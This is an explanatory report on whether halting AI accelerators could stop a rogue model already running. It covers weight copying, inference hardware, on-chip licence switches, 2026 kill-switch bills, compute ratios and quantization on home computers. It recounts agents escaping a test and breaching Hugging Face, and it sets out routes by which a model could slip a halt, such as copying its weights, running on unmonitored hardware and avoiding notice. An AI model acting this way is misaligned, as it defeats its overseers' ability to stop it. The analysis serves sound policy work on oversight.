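# Whether disabling AI accelerators would stop a rogue model that is already running

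## What an accelerator halt does and what it means for a model to be already deployed

An accelerator halt is an emergency action that stops the chips that run artificial intelligence from computing. An operator can order it, a loss of power can cause it, and in some proposals the chip shuts itself down when a permission lapses. Politicians and researchers mostly discuss it as a last resort against a rogue model, meaning an AI model acting outside the control of its developer and operators. The idea is appealing because companies train the most capable models, and mostly run them, on specialised chips in large datacentres, which have addresses, owners and electricity supplies.

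A finished model is a file that can be copied to other machines, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did. A halt that would certainly interrupt a training run might therefore leave an existing model running on machines that the halt didn't reach. The outcome depends on where the file has been copied, what hardware can run it, and what people mean by "stopped".

### Weights, inference and accelerators

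A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, whose values are set during training. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The file containing these numbers is called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The software that runs it is small by comparison, and good versions are free to download. Like any other file, the weights can be copied exactly, and the original stays where it was.

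Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and combines them with the model's parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition, which gives a score for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An AI agent adds tools to this process. A surrounding program executes the commands the model writes and feeds the results back in as more text. That program can run on a different machine from the model, even in a different country.

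Running an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can be done in parallel. An ordinary processor, like the one in a laptop or web server, has a modest number of cores designed to run varied instructions quickly. An accelerator, such as a datacentre GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and unusually fast memory. The chip has to reread the model's weights from memory as the model generates text, so memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory per second, often limits how fast the model runs. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each fills a terabyte, which is too much for one current accelerator, so operators spread it over a group of accelerators joined by fast links.

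An ordinary processor with enough memory can do the same multiplications as an accelerator and produce essentially the same text, only more slowly. Companies normally run large models on accelerators so they can serve many customers quickly and cheaply. A rogue model may have no customers, so that reason may not apply to it.

A copy is one running instance of a model, with its weights loaded on one machine or a group of machines. A model is "already deployed" when its training is over and copies of it are running. Such a model is hard to halt because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". A commercial service runs many copies at once, and disabling one chip will usually crash the copy using it while the others keep running. The file containing the weights is also stored on ordinary disks, which need no accelerator.

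### Ways to halt an accelerator

The simplest way to halt accelerators is for their operator to tell the scheduling software to end the jobs, which leaves the chips idle but still powered and ready for other work. Deciding to halt them takes longer than doing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company has since overhauled its response system. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates, according to Axios, that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company eventually wants to shut down severe cases without human involvement.

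A pause after thirty minutes is quick for an organisation, but it could come too late to stop the weights from being copied elsewhere unless something else limits outgoing traffic. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes under fourteen minutes to transfer.

Some products sold as kill switches do not affect the chips. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. This may be all a business needs, but the model can keep computing and loses access only to systems that check those credentials.

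Cutting the power is cruder and more certain. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial": "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but calls a worldwide cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". A power cut wipes the accelerators' working memory but leaves the disks intact. In practice, backup generators and legal limits complicate cutting the power.

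Both methods need somebody who knows where the chips are and has authority over them. A chip that needs continual permission to run would instead halt by default when that permission stopped arriving. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a signal that would have to reach each datacentre chip every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should need an operating licence.

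Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how such a chip could work. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among its ordinary logic. Each block performs a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or routing data, and does so only while it has a usage allowance left. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a fresh random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries bound by an agreement. The authoriser uses a secret key to produce a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse a licence. The block checks the licence against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the licence is genuine, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation then uses up one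 unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation and the chip's results become useless.

The large number of blocks is the main defence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits right beside them, whereas an attacker on a computer system usually needs to find only one hole. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a common accelerator. Petrie chose a dead-man's switch, which trips when a signal fails to arrive, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection.

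The design would be slow to stop a chip in an emergency, though. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down legitimate users. A chip with a fresh licence could keep working for days after the authoriser had decided to stop it. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so a lightly used chip would last longer than a busy one. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but more network faults would cause outages. The design is better at preventing a restart, since a chip that has lost power restarts with an allowance of zero and needs a new licence before it can do anything.

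Petrie's stated goal is to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, with a covert billion-dollar project as the main adversary. A single copy of a model needs far fewer chips than that. The scheme also has a weak point off the chip, because a thief who obtained the authoriser's keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to act together before the keys work.

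All of this is a proposal for future chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty such mechanisms by readiness and classifies on-chip metering, including Petrie's blocks, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. Even after that total of five and a half to eight years, older accelerators without the blocks would still exist. Petrie had earlier proposed a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, which could use security hardware that chips already have. It would be available sooner but would be more vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack.

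### Where the weights are

The effect any of these methods can have on a model depends on where its weights are. Most cases fall into one of three situations.

In situation A, the weights exist only on accelerators that the developer controls and on the storage that feeds them. News reports often say a model has "escaped" when an agent gets out of its test environment and reaches other companies' computers, as happened to Hugging Face, but this doesn't require the weights to move. The agent can send commands over the network while all the computation runs in the developer's own datacentre, so halting those accelerators stops the commands everywhere at once.

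In situation B, copies of the weights are on accelerators that other people run, such as a cloud company, a university or a laboratory abroad. A thief, a licensed customer or the model itself might have put them there. The hardware is still the kind that a halt acts on, but the developer's command doesn't reach it. Someone first has to discover that a copy exists, and then its operator has to agree to act or be compelled by an authority.

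In situation C, the weights are on ordinary processors, home computers or small devices. This includes gaming PCs. Their graphics cards are related to datacentre GPUs, but no datacentre operator controls them, and a halt of datacentre chips leaves them running. The important questions in this situation are how good a model these machines can run and how fast they can run it.

A model can be in more than one situation at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so situation A ends for such a model on the day it is released.

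### What "stop" can mean

People who call for a way to stop a rogue model may want any of the following:

- Computation ceases: no copy of the model is producing output.
- Nobody can restart the model, whether or not the file still exists.
- No copy of the weights remains anywhere.

A power cut in situation A stops the model within moments, once the backup supply is also off. It does little to prevent a restart, because the weights are still on the disks and the model can run again as soon as power returns and it has loaded. To rule out a restart, somebody must keep the hardware off, or keep the weights away from everyone who might run them, for as long as the danger lasts. An emergency switch is poorly suited to this task, which requires guarding the hardware or the weights for months or years.

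Erasing every copy is even harder, because it requires a complete list of where the copies are. The developer may have such a list in situation A, but nobody can be sure of having one in B or C, since a copy on a disconnected drive cannot be detected over a network. An accelerator halt does not help erase copies, because turning off a processor does not delete files.

Authorities also do not always want a model erased. The main US bill on the subject, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what it did. It does so with good reason, since investigators need the model to learn what went wrong. But the "kill" in the bill's title is misleading, because the order would end computation and leave the model intact in the developer's keeping.

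### The proposals of 2026

Governments began to consider the question seriously in the summer of 2026, and "kill switch" now refers to several different things. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes switches by the level at which they act, from the hardware and its buildings up to the software and networks through which an AI system takes actions. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over the switch, which may not be the company that made the model. At every level the action can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting a single chip or a whole datacentre, or blocking one network address or cutting the links between many. Broader actions do more collateral damage.

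Feldgoise and colleagues also argue that different incidents call for different measures. Blocking network addresses or withdrawing access may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its container without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once and more coordination. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and whom to contact. In situation A the answer to most of these questions is the developer, but in situation C there may be nobody to contact.

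The AI Kill Switch Act would operate at the company level, requiring large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut their systems down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

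The bill does not mention chips, but in practice it covers whatever hardware the company uses to run its service, which is situation A. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the likely first step towards situation B. But the order would still go to the developer, who cannot switch off someone else's machines. Lieu acknowledged another gap in an August interview recorded in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem".

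The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began inside a test. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the session.

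The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill from the Republican John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it. It would therefore reach much the same hardware, which is the hardware that the seller controls. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that such an open-ended mandate would catch search engines and medical software. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". That phrase comes from the headline of his announcement and doesn't specify whether the switch would act on chips, datacentres or only software.

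The British proposal came closest to an accelerator halt in the strict sense. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords asked the government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The headline of *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (Antipov, 2026) describes the extreme case as switching off a whole datacentre. Such a power would cover accelerators in Britain regardless of who made the model running on them, so it could reach some copies in situation B that the American bills would miss.

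The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports a Cabinet Office statement that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere. That objection applies to any switch limited by national borders, including the American ones, although the United States has far more of the world's accelerators within its reach.

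## The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it

Two short formulas give the difference between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. Both come from counting the multiplications and additions in one layer of a model. Compute is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

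### Where the two formulas come from

A layer takes a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a grid of parameters, W, to produce a new list, y. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the old ones:

y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + … + W₁ₙxₙ

Each parameter in this sum is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The same is true in every layer, so inference with a model of N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, for both input and output tokens.

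Training starts with the same calculation. The model processes a passage of existing text, and the training software measures how far its prediction of each next token was off. The software then works backwards from the last layer to the first to find how each parameter contributed to the error. At each layer it has a list, g, of how much the error would change if each of the layer's outputs changed slightly, and it does two things with that list:

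- It multiplies g by the layer's inputs, which gives a correction for each parameter, and adds the correction to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter.
- It multiplies g by the parameters themselves, which gives the corresponding list for the layer before. That is another multiplication and another addition per parameter.

The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token and the forward pass takes 2, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. The software updates the parameters only once per batch of tokens, so the updates add almost no compute. The batch grew to 134 million tokens during the training of Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

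Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by the compute needed to process one token, 2N, gives 3D. The compute used to train a model would therefore be enough to process three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters only. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them for each token. Solar Open, from the South Korean company Upstage, sends each token through eight of 128 experts, plus one more that all tokens share. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) states that each token uses 12 billion of the model's 102.6 billion parameters. The other parameters require no arithmetic for that token, but they still take up memory because the next token may need them.

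Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the text before it. Attention takes little compute when the text is short, but more as the text gets longer. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured the number of operations a language model used to generate tokens on a real chip and found it largely consistent with the standard theoretical estimates.

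### A worked example

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the necessary figures for two open-weight models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens.

- Training took 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Running it takes 2 × 13 billion, or 26 billion FLOP per token.
- The training computation would therefore pay for 96 trillion tokens.

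One server has reached 89 tokens a second with this model. At that speed, a single copy would need about 34,000 years to generate that many tokens.

The other models come out much the same:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use | Tokens the training FLOP would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 98 billion | 99 trillion |
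| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 26 billion | 96 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 26 billion | 51 trillion |
| Solar Open (planned) | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 24 billion | 60 trillion |

V4-Flash and Trinity Large need the same amount of computation per token to run, although V4-Flash took nearly twice as much to train. When a developer trains a model of a given size on more text, the extra computation is needed only once, during training. Everyone who later runs the model, including anyone who has stolen it, gets the benefit without using more computation per token.

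These figures cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained both models further, including with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to favor whatever worked. The training totals and the ratios are therefore higher than these figures show.

Regulators have mostly focused on training compute. Puri notes that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for treating a model as a systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. By the formula, pre-training V4-Pro took just under that amount and V4-Flash a quarter of it. Such a threshold identifies models when they are made, but doesn't show how many people could run them afterwards or on what hardware.

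### The hardware for each

A FLOP count has to be converted into chips and weeks to be of much use in assessing a halt. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated training costs for Chinese companies by assuming Nvidia H800 accelerators running at 15 to 35% of peak speed in pre-training. At 25%, pre-training V4-Flash would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 4,000 chips for a month. This would cost about $4 million to $8 million at their assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

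A smaller company can use fewer chips for longer. Upstage had 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months. It calculated from those limits that it could train a model with about 10 billion active parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two hundred times as much as V4-Flash. In all these cases the chips have to work as one machine, exchanging results over fast links.

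A copy of V4-Flash runs on one server. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests on a machine with four AMD MI250 accelerators, which AMD introduced in 2021. The model generated about 89 tokens a second for a single user. With 64 requests at once, it generated 1,327 tokens a second in total, or about 21 per request.

The hardware gap is roughly a thousand to one, since 4,000 chips in groups of four could hold 1,000 copies. The 34,000-year figure suggests a much larger gap. If the two kinds of chip are treated as equal, the chip-time that trained V4-Flash would run one four-chip server for only about 80 years. The two figures differ because memory bandwidth limits a chip that writes for one user, leaving most of its arithmetic units idle, while training keeps them far busier. The FLOP ratio compares the arithmetic that training and running require, and the chip ratio compares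 the equipment somebody has to own or rent. The chip ratio matters more for a halt, and a factor of a thousand is still enough that a model can run in kinds of places where it could not be trained.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a given system are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than those that could have produced it. A month-long training job on 4,000 linked accelerators involves a landlord, a large electricity bill and a purpose-built network, whereas one server with four accelerators fits in a rack among hundreds of similar machines.

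### One copy and a fleet

Running one copy of a model takes much less compute than training it. But a popular service runs a great many copies, and together they can use as much compute as training did, or more.

If a billion people each used 1,000 tokens a day from V4-Flash, they would use a trillion tokens a day in total. After 96 days, the service would have used as much computation answering users as DeepSeek used to pre-train the model. A billion users is realistic, since OpenAI has about that many worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

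Agents could use as much computation as pre-training did, even without users. The AMD server generated 64 streams of text at about 21 tokens a second each, so in principle one copy of the model could run 64 agents at once. This is possible because the chip applies each batch of weights it fetches from memory to all the streams that need them. A million agents working at that speed would need about 15,600 such servers, with 62,500 accelerators in total, and would match the pre-training computation in eight weeks.

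Those numbers include only the tokens that agents write. Agents also read a lot, such as web pages, code and the results of their own commands, and each token read for the first time takes the same 2N FLOP. But reading is faster, because the whole text is available in advance and the chip can process many tokens together. The same server read about 10,000 tokens a second when it received 16 long documents at once.

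The larger a rogue operation is, the more it resembles a training run from the outside. A million agents would need the kind of hardware that an accelerator halt is designed to reach, and their operator or host would have trouble overlooking it. Sixty-four agents would need one server. Whether 64 could do serious harm depends on how capable the model is, which cannot be determined from the compute figures.

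### What long reasoning adds

The compute needed for a task is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The number of tokens has grown a great deal because recent models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If V4-Flash answered a question directly in 500 tokens, it would use about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, and the AMD server would finish in under six seconds. With 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the same question would need a hundred times as much compute and take more than nine minutes.

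That is slow for a customer but may be fast enough for a rogue model. Working on 64 tasks at once, the server could write about 115 million tokens a day, enough for about 2,300 tasks of 50,000 tokens each. Long reasoning reduces the number of tasks a fixed set of machines can complete, but running one copy still takes the same number of machines, plus some extra memory for the longer text.

A smaller model can also make up for its size by reasoning for longer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs comparably to the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. V4-Pro has almost four times as many active parameters, so V4-Flash can write almost four times as many tokens with the same amount of computation. But V4-Flash still trails V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

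The simple formula underestimates the compute needed for very long texts, because attention then accounts for a large part of it. DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of preceding text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its earlier V3.2 model needed. By the formula, V4-Pro needs at least 98 billion operations per token, so V3.2 must have needed more than 360 billion. V3.2 had fewer active parameters, so most of those operations must have been for attention. V4's designers reduced the compute needed by compressing the stored record of earlier text, which makes long-running agents much cheaper to operate.

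The cost per token is falling in other ways too. Months after V4, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a base model that performs on a par with V4-Pro's while activating 8 or 16 billion parameters instead of 49 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, a range too wide to support much beyond the direction of the trend. Much of the improvement comes from training new models, so an existing copy of V4-Pro did not become cheaper to run when DeepSeek released a more efficient successor. However, whoever held that copy could switch to the successor, because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

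### How laboratories divide their computing

Company accounts rarely separate training from inference. They more often distinguish research and development (R&D), which includes training, from the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. For three other companies, Epoch AI has compiled the spending in dollars:

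| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from filings they made before going public. Anthropic's figures are less certain. The news site The Information reported $4.1 billion in training costs and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion in revenue, and Epoch assumed that the other 60% of revenue went to inference. If that 60% included other costs of serving customers, the true inference figure would be smaller. The ordering still makes sense, because Z.ai had only $27 million in revenue in its half-year and so had few customers to serve, while the two companies with the most users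 spent the largest shares on inference.

R&D also covers much more than training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over periods that ended in 2025. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If OpenAI's proportion still held in 2025, when R&D took about half of its compute, final training runs would have used around 5% of its total compute. These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs' share of FLOP could be higher.

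The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model writes out attempts at problems, and producing synthetic data is inference too. An accelerator in a laboratory's research cluster may spend much of its time doing the same work as one that serves customers.

Most published figures for 2026 are totals that don't show how much compute went to inference. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). That is more than four-fifths of what Epoch's figures imply for the whole of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Inference appears to be growing quickly. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)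 said that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole.

A single copy is very hard to pick out among all this activity. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 accelerators at the end of 2025. A server with eight H100s is about 1/200,000 of that. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute then, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Other companies and institutions had the rest.

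## Running large models on ordinary processors and home computers

To run on an ordinary computer, which an accelerator halt would not affect, a large model needs enough memory to hold its weights and enough memory bandwidth to read them at a useful speed. Arithmetic speed matters much less, except when the model has to process a long text.

### Fitting the weights in memory

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits each one uses:

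memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

All the parameters count here, not only the active ones. For three sizes of model the formula gives:

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| 5 trillion | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB |

Qwen-3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example of the smallest size. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, from late 2024 and early 2025, each have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The 5-trillion-parameter model is hypothetical and represents the largest commercial models, whose sizes developers rarely publish.

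At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model would fit in a laptop with 16 GB of memory, with little room left for anything else. It fits easily in the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Apple's computers share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics unit. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) puts the largest such pool at 512 GB, which is enough for DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits.

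Servers can hold larger models. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a machine with two AMD server processors and 24 memory modules of 48 GB, or 1.15 TB in total. That is more than enough for R1 at 8 bits, but too little for the 5-trillion-parameter model even at 4 bits. Using 128 GB modules instead would provide 3 TB, which is enough for the larger model at 4 bits. Another option is to split the model over several machines, which adds network delays.

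Ordinary memory is also cheaper, at about $3 per gigabyte compared with about $30 for the stacked memory on datacentre accelerators, according to Wang and colleagues.

A running model needs some memory beyond its weights, mainly for a record of the text it is working on. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, ran a 4-bit version of R1 with room for 32,000 tokens and found that it used about 50% more memory than the weights alone. Newer designs such as DeepSeek-V4 compress this record.

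### How quantization works

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits each. A common method works like this:

1. The software divides each layer's weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128.
2. In each group it finds the weight furthest from zero and chooses a scale that puts this weight at the end of the available range. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7.
3. It divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number in four bits. It stores the scale once for the whole group.
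4. When the model runs, the processor multiplies each stored number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

Suppose a group of four weights is 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. With a scale of 0.1, the software stores them as 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the model later uses 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The large weights barely change, but the smallest becomes zero. Two bits allow only four whole numbers, such as −2 to 1. The scale would then have to be 0.7 to store 0.70 as 1, and the other three weights would become zero.

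Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, and many files also keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The "4-bit" R1 that Zhao and colleagues tested averages 4.82 bits per weight, so it takes 404 GB instead of the 336 GB that the formula gives for exactly four bits.

Rounding each weight to the nearest value is not always the best way to preserve the output of the whole layer. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and choose the stored values so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Anyone with the weights can do this without retraining the model.

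Developers can also build the rounding into training, so that the model learns to work with it. DeepSeek did this for the expert weights, which make up most of the size of its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the training software keeps a precise master copy of each weight but calculates with the rounded version. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking among other open-weight models released with 4-bit expert weights. Someone who downloads one of these models gets a small file at full quality, because the developer tested and released the model in that form.

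### What quantization costs in quality

Zhao and colleagues compared quantized versions of the full 671-billion-parameter models with the originals, which DeepSeek publishes at 8 bits. They used nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. These are the relative falls in the average score:

| Version | Average bits per weight | Loss, R1 | Loss, V3 (March 2025) |
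|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.82 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3-bit, standard | 3.81 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 3-bit, with more bits for sensitive layers | 3.59 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2-bit, standard | 2.91 | not tested | 14.7% |
| 2-bit, with more bits for sensitive layers | 2.70 | 0.9% | not tested |

Losses of 1% or less are too small to rank the versions, because scores on the hardest mathematics test varied by several points between runs. The standard 2-bit version of V3 is clearly worse, with its score on that test falling from 58% to 31%. The 2-bit version of R1 is smaller, at 2.70 bits and about 226 GB, but lost less than 1%. R1 is a different model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the choice of which weights to round matters a great deal.

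Reducing a model's numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits barely reduces its performance. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of 0.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model, which is well within measurement noise.

These benchmarks mostly consist of separate questions. An agent takes many steps, and each depends on the last, so the effect of a small rise in the error rate could accumulate. The results for agents are mixed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues, who found that 4-bit models lost 1 to 3% on tool use but 10 to 15% on realistic applications.

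In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why such losses can be hard to see. They ran agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits on simulated customer-service jobs for a shop and a phone company, with 456 conversations for each combination of model and job. Quantization did not significantly change any model's final score, but one model, Gemma-4-31B, made many more mistakes along the way in the phone company job. The share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Almost all of these were real tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone.

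The score hardly changed because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results allowing only two failures, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Nearly all the mistakes were ones the model already made at 16 bits, and Qwen-3.6, which rarely made them, was unaffected. Reducing the models to 8 bits did no significant damage. A prompt that listed the available tools after each failure removed most of the errors at 4 bits.

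A rogue model could often retry after a mistake. A failed command on its own machine delays it by a few seconds. Repeated mistakes on somebody else's system are riskier, because they can lock an account or attract attention.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on competition programming problems and let them run and revise their code. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, although the largest, with 32 billion parameters, dropped by about 3 points. At 16 bits, the smallest model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after testing its code. With one 4-bit method, it solved none without running code and 25 after testing. All the models scored zero on the hard problems at every precision, so the experiment could not detect a loss of ability there.

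Below 4 bits, agents' performance seems to drop suddenly rather than gradually. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models using tools in Polish and found little steady decline from 8 bits down to 3, followed by a collapse at 2. None of these studies covers work lasting hours or days. The phone company conversations were among the longer tests, with a median of about 16 agent turns.

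### The ceiling on writing speed

To write a token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory once. That sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the upper bound for a model writing a single stream of text. A faster processor with the same memory would barely help. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary processor that performs a trillion operations a second and reads 50 GB a second from memory. It would need to perform 20 operations for each byte it reads to stay fully busy, but a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations, or four per byte. Its arithmetic units would therefore be idle about 80% of the time.

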